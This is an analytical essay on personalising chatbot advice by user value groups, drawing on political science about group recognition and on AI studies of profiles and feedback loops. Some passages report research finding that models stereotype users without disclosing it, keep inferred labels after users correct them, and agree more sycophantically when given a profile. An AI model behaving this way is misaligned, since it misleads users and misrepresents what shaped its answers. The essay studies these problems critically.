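| Control | What the user can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the label | Read that the system treats him as a member of bloc B, and why | The system lists what he said but not what it guessed |
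| Changing it | Choose another bloc, or none | His next message about church puts him back |
| Erasing inferences | Delete the label and the conclusions drawn from it | The old conversations remain, and the system draws the same conclusions again |
| Taking a history elsewhere | Move his conversations and preferences to another product | The label goes with them |
| A decent default | Get good answers without belonging to a bloc | The default is another bloc's view under a neutral name |

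People need to know which group a chatbot has put them in before they can choose to leave it. This is Galston's condition of knowledge. A chatbot can fail it more completely than a church can, because an Amish teenager knows that she is Amish, while a chatbot can assign people to a group without telling them.

Models can infer which groups people belong to without asking them anything. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models people's Reddit comments and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got up to 85% right on its first guess. The clues were often minor. For example, someone who complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" was probably in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions. The researchers told the models to guess, so the results don't show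 whether chatbots do this in ordinary conversation.

Other work suggests that chatbots stereotype users unprompted. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban et al., 2024) found that models gave racially stereotyped recommendations both when users stated their identity and when they only hinted at it. The models also failed to tell users that their identity had influenced the recommendations. Users therefore can't reliably find out whether a chatbot assumed they were religious by asking it.

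Changing the label may not work either. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández, 2025) tested models on conversations written to contain stereotyped hints about the user, and examined both the models' answers and their internal states. The models inferred the user's demographic group from the hints, and for several groups the inference persisted even after the user explicitly claimed to belong to a different one. In the wedding case, the man could say "I'm not religious any more" and still get advice meant for bloc B because he had mentioned a choir and a fast. In the study, adjusting the models' internal states to match what the user had said largely corrected the problem, but only developers can make that adjustment.

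*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) describes an experiment that gave users some control over how a chatbot classified them. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read a small Llama model's internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and economic status. They displayed these estimates beside the chat and let users change them, which also changed the model's answers. Participants in a small trial valued seeing the estimates, and some noticed biased answers they would otherwise have missed. Nobody has shown that this works equally well for something as complicated as a person's religious views.

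### What the assistants offer

The main assistants had several of these controls by the end of 2025, mostly as part of their memory features. ChatGPT users could read a list of saved memories and delete them one by one. In April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, and users could turn this off. Anthropic let Claude users read and edit a written summary of what Claude remembered. Google's Gemini began drawing on past chats by default in August 2025, and users could turn this off too. All three assistants had a temporary or incognito mode and let people export their conversations.

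These controls work better on what an assistant has stored than on what it infers. A user can delete the memory "sings in a church choir" without learning whether the model had been treating him as devout. Turning memory off prevents old conversations from influencing new ones, but the model can still make guesses about him from the current one. OpenAI's rule against guessing which perspective a user would like to hear is useful, but it gives him no way to check whether the model has guessed.

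OpenAI does offer a fuller form of exit from one inferred group, people under 18. In January 2026 it began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as the times of day they were active and the age of their accounts. Users it takes for minors get a more restricted version. They can see in their settings whether the restrictions apply, and adults can have them lifted by proving their age, for instance with a selfie. A company can therefore tell people about an inferred label and let them appeal. But nobody can prove with a photograph that he prefers S, and a company that demanded evidence of values would be acting like a religious court, so the user's word has to be enough to leave a value bloc.

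Moving to another company takes more than exporting a file. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to receive, in a form that other software can read, the personal data they have provided. Regulators have advised that this right does not cover what a company has inferred from the data. That may suit someone who wants to get rid of a label, but a person who has spent two years teaching a chatbot how he thinks about his faith could lose much of what it learned. A good export would separate the user's own statements from the system's guesses, so that he could take only his statements.

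Children need one more safeguard. Parents in bloc B might choose a tutor that answers from within their religion when their daughter is eight. If that setting and the tutor's ten years of memory carry over when she turns 18, she will still be a member without ever having been asked whether she wants to be. The system could ask her then, in private, and let her start with an empty history.

Finally, people who leave need somewhere to go, as Kukathas and Ben-Porath both recognised. Suppose the chatbot answers by bloc and gives everyone else S. If the three dissenters who find it easiest to leave do so, the number of satisfied people rises from 65 to 68. If leaving takes one click and all ten go, it rises to 75. But the 15 members of bloc A who prefer R gain nothing by leaving, because the default gives them the same answer as their bloc did. They would have to join bloc B, whose members might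 not want them, and whose other views they might not share. The ten people who prefer M (the mixed answer) have no bloc to leave. The right of exit helps these 25 people only if the chatbot asks those outside the blocs what kind of advice they want.

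## Whether recognition hardens groups

A designer who recognises a bloc may make it harder to leave over time. Critics of group rights call this entrenchment, meaning that recognition makes a group's boundary or official values harder to change. This can happen in three ways, which need not occur together. People may cling to a label because something valuable depends on it. Leaders may keep a division alive because their own positions depend on it. And members' opinions may drift towards the group's official view, so that an initially false claim that they all share certain values gradually becomes true.

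Each process needs its own evidence. For example, when a Bosnian politician re-registers as a Croat to take a vacant seat, that is evidence that the label is worth having, but not evidence about what Croats believe.

### Labels that bring benefits

If posts or money depend on a group's size, people have a reason to claim membership and to press others to do the same. Before Bosnia's 2013 census, for example, campaigners urged Muslims to declare themselves Bosniacs rather than Bosnians, who count as "Others".

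Boundaries between groups can also harden without legal recognition. In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Posner compared Chewas and Tumbukas on both sides of the border between Malawi and Zambia. The cultural differences between the two peoples were the same in both countries, but they were political rivals in Malawi and mostly allies in Zambia. Many villagers in Malawi said they would not marry a member of the other group or vote for one. Posner argued that each group was large enough to be a useful voting bloc in Malawi but too small in Zambia, where politicians appealed to easterners as a whole.

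Official categories may also harden groups. Lieberman and Singh (2012) argue in *The Institutional Origins of Ethnic Violence* that people become more conscious of an ethnic identity when state institutions sort them by it. They expect this whether a government wants to dominate a group, wants to accommodate it or has no particular aim. If they are right, an AI designer who recognises groups may harden them despite good intentions.

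Lieberman and Singh tested the idea in *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict* (2017), using censuses from 1946 to 2005. In 74% of their yearly observations, the country counted people by race, tribe, religion, language or a similar category. Their estimates imply that the odds of a new ethnic war were two to three times as high in these countries as in comparable countries that did not count people this way. Such wars were rare, starting in only 1.6% of all yearly observations.

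Governments may count the groups that already quarrel, which Lieberman and Singh call a "chicken-and-egg" problem. They allowed for several measures of diversity in 28 estimates, and the link between counting and conflict remained in all of them, though by a lenient statistical standard. Diversity alone also does not create political divisions. Lieberman and Singh point out that nearly every African country contained several peoples in the late nineteenth century, yet later researchers found no politically relevant ethnic groups in some of those countries.

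Comparing each country with itself over time is a better way to tell whether the counting or the groups came first, but the evidence from this comparison is less secure. In it, Lieberman and Singh found that counting increased the number of politically relevant groups only when they left China, Russia and the Soviet Union out of the data. They regard the three as extreme cases and trust the results without them. That is defensible, but a finding about cause should ideally not depend on excluding them. A census also gives nobody a veto or a seat, so the study supports the claim that official labels matter but doesn't show how much harm power-sharing does.

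A private chatbot setting gives people little reason to keep a label, but that changes if the label brings influence over training. If bloc B's weight depended on how many users registered as members, its clergy would have good reason to urge every believer to register, including the ten who prefer S (decide for yourself). Their registrations would then add weight to R (follow the religious rule).

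### Leaders who gain from division

The political scientist Donald Horowitz has long argued that consociation rewards the wrong leaders. In *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States* (2008), he imagines a society of 60% As and 40% Bs in which everyone votes for their own group's party, so the Bs lose every election. Horowitz agrees with Lijphart that this is unacceptable, but he objects to guaranteeing each group a share of power whether or not its leaders are willing to compromise.

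He worries about outbidding, a process that Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle described in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972). Suppose the A party governs with the B party and agrees to pay for B schools. A new party can then tell the As that their leaders have sold them out. The old A party cannot make up the lost votes among Bs, because Bs vote only for the B party. Its best defence is to become less willing to compromise, and the B party faces the same pressure from its own rivals. A grand coalition can therefore end up as a shrinking group of moderates with extremists on both sides.

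Horowitz adds that group guarantees can turn ordinary decisions into communal ones. In Northern Ireland, he writes, the communities bargained elaborately even over the site of a hospital or a nursery. He also cites research by Steven Wilkinson, which found more ethnic violence in India when the country had consociational features than when it did not. Governments may have adopted those features because violence was rising, so the correlation does not show that the features caused the violence.

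Horowitz would rather give politicians a reason to seek votes outside their own group, an approach called centripetalism. Since 1978, for instance, Nigeria's constitutions have required a winning presidential candidate to have support spread across two-thirds of the states, so a candidate popular with only one ethnic group cannot win. Under the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates, a candidate from one group may need second-choice votes from another. Both rules allow ethnic parties but give them an electoral incentive to be moderate.

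### The dispute over Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland seemed to confirm the outbidding argument. In 2003 the DUP and Sinn Féin overtook their more moderate rivals, the Ulster Unionists and the Social Democratic and Labour Party. Horowitz points to their success and to surveys that found a considerable decline in moderation between the communities.

Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary read the same elections differently in *Extremist Outbidding in Ethnic Party Systems Is Not Inevitable* (2009). They argue that voters in a power-sharing system may want a tough negotiator to represent them without wanting the negotiations to fail. They call a party that wins votes this way an "ethnic tribune party". As the DUP and Sinn Féin grew, both moved towards the centre. Sinn Féin accepted the police, and in 2007 the DUP agreed to govern with Sinn Féin. Mitchell and his co-authors also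 found that the two communities' opinions on the main political issues had moved closer together.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Support for a party with an extreme reputation looks like hardening if we count votes, but not if we look at what the party then does. The surveys Horowitz relied on also came from the first few years after the 1998 agreement, when the new institutions kept breaking down.

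Later elections mostly support Mitchell and his co-authors. In 1998, members who were neither unionist nor nationalist won eight of the Assembly's 108 seats. In 2022 they won 18 of 90, even though the rules on cross-community votes give them less power than members of either side. If recognition had hardened the two communities, this group should have shrunk.

Outbidding has not disappeared, however. The DUP left the government in February 2022 over trade rules that treated Northern Ireland differently from the rest of the United Kingdom. Traditional Unionist Voice, a harder-line party, had been attacking the DUP on the issue, and that May it won 7.6% of the vote, nearly three times its previous share. Parties do face the pressure Horowitz describes, but it does not always decide the outcome. Nobody can say how opinions would have developed without power-sharing.

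### How a model could learn from its own influence

Members of a bloc can also become more alike even without politicians' help. Suppose a developer trains a separate reward model for bloc B, in which 20 members prefer R and ten prefer S. The reward model scores R higher, so the chatbot recommends R to all 30. After months of reading good arguments for R, a few of the ten change their minds. Others still prefer S, but the chatbot asks them to choose between two answers that are both versions of R, and they pick one.

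The developer uses these choices to train the next version. The data may appear to show 24 members for R and six for S, so the next version gives S even less room. The developer cannot tell from the choices alone which members were persuaded and which had no other option. If frustrated dissenters stop using the chatbot, the data will look even more unanimous.

This loop depends on people being open to influence, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. But this was a single session on a subject about which many people have no settled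 view, and religious convictions are probably harder to change.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, of how much small movements might add up to. Suppose 10% of the variation in people's values lies between blocs and 90% within them, and that each round of advice and retraining moves every member 10% of the way to their bloc's average. After one round, each member's distance from the average falls to 90% of what it was. Because variance is based on squared distances, the variance within the bloc falls to 81% of its previous level.

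After ten rounds, the variance within blocs has fallen from 90 to 90 × 0.81¹⁰, or about 10.9. The variance between blocs is still 10, because their averages have not moved, so the share between blocs is now 10/20.9, or about 48%. A person's bloc label now predicts their values far better, even though the blocs are no further apart. A researcher who began studying the population at this point might conclude that the designer had been right to use blocs from the start.

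The result depends heavily on the starting point. In the countries that Desmet and his co-authors studied, differences between ethnic groups account for only about 1.2% of the variation in values, and the same ten rounds would raise that share to about 9%.

The averages can also move if the chatbot promotes the majority's view instead of the average. In the earlier example, bloc B's R supporters rate the wedding rule 9 out of 10 and its S supporters rate it 0, for an average of 6. If each round moves the S supporters 10% of the way to 9, they reach 5.9 after ten rounds, and the bloc's average rises to about 8. Bloc B becomes more uniform and more different from everyone else.

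### The lock-in hypothesis

The calculation assumes that people keep moving and that nothing pulls them back. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a similar loop in more detail in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, though between one model and all its users rather than within separate groups. They use "lock-in" to mean that an idea becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives fade.

In one mathematical model, each person estimates an unknown number using their own noisy observations and the answer of an AI that has combined everybody's current beliefs. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. The AI makes the same mistake about each person's beliefs. Both sides therefore count the same evidence repeatedly and become overconfident.

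The outcome depends on how much weight the AI and each user give the other's beliefs. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With n users, beliefs settle on the truth if n × λ₁ × λ₂ is below 1 and are certain not to if it is above 1. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1.

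The unknown number could be a fact about a group, such as the share of bloc B that supports R. Members would learn about it from each other and from the chatbot, and could all become convinced of a wrong figure. Suppose both kinds of trust were 0.15 and each bloc had its own model. The product of group size and the two trust levels would be 1.35 for the 60 members of bloc A and 0.68 for the 30 members of bloc B, so only bloc A would lock in an error. If all 100 people shared one model, the product would be 2.25.

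Smaller groups are therefore safer if trust stays the same, but it may not. People could easily trust a model of their own community more than a general one, and if both kinds of trust rose to 0.2, bloc B would pass the threshold too. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. They also warn that a personal model only shrinks the echo chamber to one user. By their formula, though, lock-in between one user and a model requires at least one of them to trust the other more than itself.

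This theory concerns questions with a true answer. To study opinions, the researchers ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debate forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people believed that the authority was an expert, but it got its views from them. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale.

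One of the topics was the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Opinions began in two camps, but after 200 rounds they were concentrated near one extreme. In this case, a single shared authority eliminated one camp's view instead of hardening the division between the camps. The researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the result shows what a trusting population might do, not how much real people trust chatbots.

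Their evidence from real use is mixed. They analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over a year, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

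Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and are not sure why the drops occurred. People may have begun using the models for different tasks. The conversations also include no record of users' values or communities, so the study cannot show whether members of any group became more alike.

### Learning from everyone, a bloc or one person

The effect of the loop depends on whose choices the model learns from. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) simulated this for writing style in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. Each simulated author has a preferred style and repeatedly moves towards a mixture of that style and the model's. Either all authors share the same model, or each has one that learns partly from that author and partly from the whole population.

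They simulated 100 authors for 200 steps and repeated the simulation 100 times. They measured diversity as the average difference between two authors' styles, which would be zero if everyone wrote alike. Diversity ended at about 0.057 when the authors' models learned only from the population, and three times higher, at 0.171, when each model learned only from its own author.

The reason follows from their equations, in which λ is the weight authors give to the model's style and ρ is the share of the feedback that is personal. If λ is the same for everyone, the difference between two authors' styles settles at (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) of the difference between their preferred styles. When λ = 0.5, this fraction is one half if none of the feedback is personal and 1 if all of it is.

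Thejaswi and colleagues did not model value blocs or test real writers, but their equations can be extended to a model that learns from one bloc. The table shows the result for values instead of style, with λ = 0.5 and the same starting point as before.

| The model learns from | Variance between blocs | Variance within blocs | Share between blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (the start) | 10 | 90 | 10% |
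| Everyone together | 2.5 | 22.5 | 10% |
| The user's own bloc | 10 | 22.5 | 31% |
| The user alone | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Learning from everyone makes all 100 people more alike, but the gap between the blocs does not grow relative to the differences within them. Learning from each bloc separately preserves the gap but removes most of the disagreement within each bloc. Critics of recognition fear this hardening, and a developer could cause it while trying to protect diversity.

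The share stops at 31% because people's own preferences keep pulling them back. In the earlier calculation nothing did, so the share would eventually have approached 100%. The final figure depends heavily on λ, the weight people give the model. It would be 12% with a weight of 0.1 and 92% with a weight of 0.9. Nobody has measured this weight for moral or religious values, so the danger could be minor or severe.

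### Expiry dates

Perhaps a designer could recognise groups temporarily. The political scientist Timothy Sisk has called for an "obsolescing pact", a power-sharing agreement that gives way to more ordinary democracy once people feel safe. In *Ethnic Power Sharing*, Horowitz (2014) doubts that anyone knows how to make that transition happen. Each group can block changes to the agreement, and minorities have little reason to give up their guarantees.

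Horowitz counts 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of them adopted any form of power-sharing in central government, formal or informal, that was not meant to be temporary. Many of these arrangements never took effect or ended within three years. Nine proved durable, and Horowitz thinks only four to six achieved a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing. So recognition often collapses instead of becoming permanent, but it is hard to end peacefully and on purpose.

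A time limit on power-sharing works best when the arrangement ends unless somebody acts to extend it. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 gave every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in parliament a share of the cabinet, but only until 1999, and the permanent constitution did not continue the arrangement. Lebanon's 1989 agreement left abolishing sectarian politics as a goal for later, and it has still not happened.

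Even a fixed expiry date can fail to end a group's reserved seats if the group has enough votes. India's 1950 constitution reserved seats in parliament for Dalits and tribal peoples for ten years. Parliament has extended the period every time, most recently to 2030. But in 2020 it did not renew the two seats for Anglo-Indians, a small community of mixed European and Indian descent. Dalits may well still need their seats, but the contrast suggests that expiry dates are most likely to take effect when a group is too small to resist them.

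A developer could enforce an expiry date more easily, since no bloc can veto the company's decisions. For example, every bloc's profile could lapse after a year unless new evidence supported it. But if the evidence came from members who had spent that year reading answers based on the profile, the profile would have helped produce the evidence used to renew it.

One solution is to give a random tenth of each bloc's members answers that ignore the label, and to base the bloc's next profile only on their choices. Comparing them with the other members would also show whether the label was changing people's opinions. This would work for a religion with a million users, but in bloc B it would mean relying on three people, who might still pick up the bloc's answers from their friends.

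### Redrawing the groups

Regularly redrawing boundaries keeps recognition but stops any one boundary from becoming permanent. Horowitz gives an example from Nigeria, where the Hausa-Fulani controlled the large Northern Region and used it to win national power. After the government divided the north into ten states, the Hausa-Fulani dominated only six and had more reason to cooperate with other peoples.

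Redrawing boundaries can also help the strongest group. Malaysia's governing coalition once needed both Malay and Chinese votes, which encouraged its leaders to compromise. But the main Malay party gained influence over constituency boundaries, and successive changes packed Chinese voters into large districts where their votes elected fewer members. Horowitz concludes that such a system needs independent commissions and courts, which many divided countries lack. A company that redraws its users' blocs has no independent check unless it arranges one.

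An algorithm that sorts users by their recent choices would be less open to deliberate manipulation, but it could still reproduce the old blocs. In the first calculation, the share of variation between blocs rises from 10% to 48% in ten rounds, so an algorithm would find the boundary much more easily at the end than at the beginning. Redrawing the blocs would need the same untouched sample that an expiry date would need.

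### Exposure to other views

A chatbot could also interrupt the loop by sometimes showing members what people outside their bloc think. Suppose five of the ten rounds move everyone 10% of the way to the average of the whole population, and the other five move them 10% of the way to their bloc's average. Differences between blocs then make up 24% of the total variation at the end, instead of 48%. But total variation falls from 100 to about 14, instead of 21, so the blocs are less distinct partly because everyone has become more alike.

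Real people may not move towards the views they see. For *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that shared messages from the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, while Democrats changed little. A patient chatbot might do better than a stream of partisan messages, but the experiment shows that random exposure to opposing views does not automatically reduce polarization.

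The chatbot would probably help more by showing several views with the reasons for each, without recommending the average. The 10 S supporters in bloc B would then see that their view exists, and the 20 R supporters would not think the chatbot was trying to talk them out of their religion.

### The risk of absorption

Defenders of recognition can reply that groups also change without it. In the table, a model that learns from everyone reduces the variation between blocs from 10 to 2.5, so their averages are half as far apart. The smaller bloc moves further because the larger one has more influence on the common average. Critics who consider only how recognition hardens groups accept the majority's influence without examining it.

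France gave the Bretons no standing as a people, and its schools taught in French and sometimes punished children for speaking Breton. The language had about a million speakers around 1950 and roughly 200,000 by 2018. Recognition might have made the line between Bretons and other French people more rigid, but Breton culture did not develop freely without it.

Whether absorption is unjust depends on why people change their minds. If the 20 R supporters in bloc B hear good arguments and decide that S is right, nobody has wronged them. They are wronged if they switch because a model keeps repeating the majority's choices and then treats their agreement as new evidence. The same test applies inside the bloc, where the ten S supporters may be giving in only because the bloc's own model keeps repeating the choices of the bloc's majority.

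A developer can guard against absorption without assigning members an official view. It can keep religious texts and devout annotators in the training data, include R among the answers people compare, and let anyone ask for it. These measures keep R available to its supporters in both blocs without requiring the chatbot to tell bloc B's dissenters that R is their view. In the table, only a model that learns from the user alone preserves differences both between and within blocs.

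## Giving each person a profile of their own

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that developers should build a record of what each user values, because a model trained on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. Suppose 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like cautious ones. A model trained on the pool will tend to be direct with everybody. If people also split 60 to 40 on how formal and how detailed an answer should be, and their tastes on one matter don't predict their tastes on the others, about 22 people in 100 get what they want on all three and about six get it on none.

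Gârbacea's best argument is that changing one person's settings need not take anything away from anyone else. Gârbacea also argues, on grounds of autonomy, that people should define their own values rather than be given those of mostly Western, educated, English-speaking annotators.

The argument that nobody loses works well for tone and length. It is weaker for the man with the wedding invitation, because his sister has a stake in the advice he gets. Gârbacea partly allows for this by proposing "bounded personalization", which lets style and level of expertise vary freely, requires safeguards such as user control on value-laden topics, and keeps factual accuracy, safety information and protection of third parties the same for everyone. The wedding question is value-laden, so it would need those safeguards.

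Critics might object that most people are already satisfied with current chatbots. Gârbacea answers that these users have nothing better to compare them with, and that high average satisfaction can hide the people a chatbot serves badly. Gârbacea adds that developers can limit costs by storing a small add-on for each user instead of a whole model. The paper also cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on a benchmark called LaMP, but LaMP largely tests tasks such as writing a headline in a particular author's style, so we can learn little about values from it.

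### How a value profile works

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) builds profiles from a standard psychological questionnaire. Respondents read descriptions of 57 imaginary people and rate how similar each one is to them. The answers give scores for the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's system, including tradition, achievement and caring for others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measure each score against the person's own average, so a negative score means that the value matters less to that person than their values do on average.

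For each question, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the person's score for that value and picks the two values with the highest results. Suppose the man scores +1.0 on tradition, +0.8 on caring and −0.6 on independent thought, and the relevance ratings are 1, 1 and 0.5. The results are 1.0, 0.8 and −0.3, so the system instructs the chatbot to emphasise tradition and caring. It also instructs the chatbot to give less emphasis to independent thought, which is relevant to the question but unimportant to him.

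Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on invented dilemmas, using 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. They used another language model to label the values each answer expressed, then calculated the correlation between the order of those values and the order in the person's profile. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

| What the chatbot had to go on | Correlation with the person's values | Quality of reasoning, out of 5 |
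|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics added almost nothing, and a few relevant values worked better than the whole profile. But human readers noticed much less difference. On a scale from 1 to 6, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed the selected values, giving 4.62 with the selection and 4.44 without it. They did not rate the version with extra training, which might have done better. The method also worked less well for people who care most about status, achievement or wealth, perhaps because models emphasize caring and caution by default.

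A profile like this doesn't determine the answer to the wedding question. Tradition and caring suggest M (the mixed answer), but another man with the same scores might think that caring for his sister means keeping her from sin, and so prefer R (follow the religious rule). Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to predict users' choices, so the chatbot would still have to ask the user.

A profile can also be a written description. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), language models read some of a person's ratings and summarised the values behind them. The summaries kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings and were more informative than demographics.

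### How much individual tuning adds

In the best test with real users so far, individual profiles had only a small advantage. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries, who had all rated chatbots' answers two years earlier, talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one version on each person's own ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. A third had a description of the person in its instructions, and the fourth was the ordinary model.

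On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the individually trained version 5.8 points above the ordinary model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. Training on a varied group of people therefore accounted for three-quarters of the gain, and knowing the individual added only 1.5 points. The version with a description scored 3.6 points below the ordinary model, largely because its answers were shorter.

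The result weakens the case for profiles as a general improvement, but it doesn't settle how much they help people with the most unusual views. The model was also small, and each person had originally supplied only about 45 ratings on a wide range of topics. The study does seem to weaken the objection that people's preferences are too unstable to record. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences.

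### How groups return

A new user has no record, so the first guess has to come from other people. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) puts this formally: before a user has made any choices, everything the system believes about his preferences comes from its prior, the estimate it starts with, which developers can base on population data. Insurers have the same problem with new customers. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives a standard solution, which blends the customer's own record with the average for similar customers. Applied to values, it is

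estimate = w × the person's own mean + (1 − w) × the group mean, where w = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of answers the person has given, and k is the variance among one person's answers divided by the variance between people's true averages. Suppose bloc B's members rate, from 0 to 10, how much weight religious rules should have in various everyday decisions. The bloc's average is 6. One member's answers typically have a variance of 8 across decisions, and the members' true averages have a variance of 2, so k is 4. The table shows the estimate for a member whose answers average 3.

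| Answers so far | Weight on his own answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 12 | 75% | 3.75 |
| 36 | 90% | 3.3 |

A member's group label is useful evidence about his views at first, but it matters less as he says more. A chatbot that answers him only as a member of his group keeps w, the weight on his own statements, at zero however much he says, so it treats the label as a fixed status rather than as evidence.

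The group label loses weight more slowly when the group's members are more alike. If the variance between bloc B's members were 0.5 instead of 2, k would be 16, and the member would need 16 answers before his own record counted for half. This is reasonable on average, since unusual answers from a uniform group are more likely to be noise, but dissenters in the most uniform groups need to give the most answers before their profiles reflect their views. A plain statement should count for much more than one noisy answer, so if the man says "I want to go to the wedding", the chatbot has no reason to average that with his congregation's opinions.

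Someone who has answered 36 questions about religion may have answered none about money. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) fills such gaps using patterns in other people's preferences. For example, users who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too. After a few well-chosen questions, the method's predictions matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning.

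A model still needs other people's data even after a user has said a lot. In *PRISM-X*, the individually trained model represented each person as a mixture of components learned from all the participants. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that such methods work only if the users are diverse enough to reveal how people differ. If hardly any devout people contribute data, a model may be unable to represent a devout user well, however many questions he answers.

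The starting average can come from everyone, or from the people whose answers are most like the user's, whatever their religion or country. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* found that clusters based on people's profiles explained their ratings better than the most predictive demographic groups did. But current models may not rely less on a group label as they learn more about the person, which the formula requires, since stated values only moved GPT-5.1 towards the group's centre in Zhong and colleagues' test.

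### Five days with a personalised adviser

Accurate profiles could still affect users badly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about the user, another's had summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and a third's had a description of the user based on a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

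People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, although people with a personalised chatbot noticed the personalisation. Personalisation also didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test at the end. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation for these outcomes. But since everyone used a chatbot, the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same survey questions every day.

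People whose chatbot remembered them increased their sharing of personal details faster than the others did, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. Both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session. Memory can't explain this, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The chatbot's instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off.

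By the end of the study, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so replaces human advisers less easily. This is a guess, and five days of assigned topics reveal little about years of ordinary use. But the study does not support the idea that personal profiles make people attached to chatbots.

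### Privacy, flattery and isolation

If the man's relatives found his value profile, they could learn that he doubts his religion before he has told anyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that the information that helps a chatbot give him suitable advice could help someone else persuade him. They want systems to ask users for consent, let them withdraw it, and tell them whenever an answer has been tailored to their values. Gârbacea would let people inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

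Asking people directly would partly answer this objection. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated methods that rely on their explicit judgments at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about them. If the system selects values for each question, the profile could also stay on the user's phone, which would send the chatbot only the values it needed. Over many questions, though, the company could reconstruct most of the profile.

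Flattery is a better-documented problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement that the facts did not justify. Putting a description of the supposed user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The users were invented, and the researchers don't claim that the increase would be the same in ordinary use.

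The usual reply is that personalising an answer does not require agreeing with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends that models recognise a user's political views but introduce other perspectives when appropriate. If the man prefers R, a model can explain how to decline the invitation kindly without flattering him. It would be flattering him if it agreed that his sister surely won't mind when everything he has described suggests that she will. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for correction, which should help if the system can recognise such tasks.

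In *PRISM-X*, training on preferences made the pooled version more flattering as well as the individual ones, and people gave higher ratings to answers that flattered them. A developer who judges a profile by how much users like its answers may therefore be rewarding flattery.

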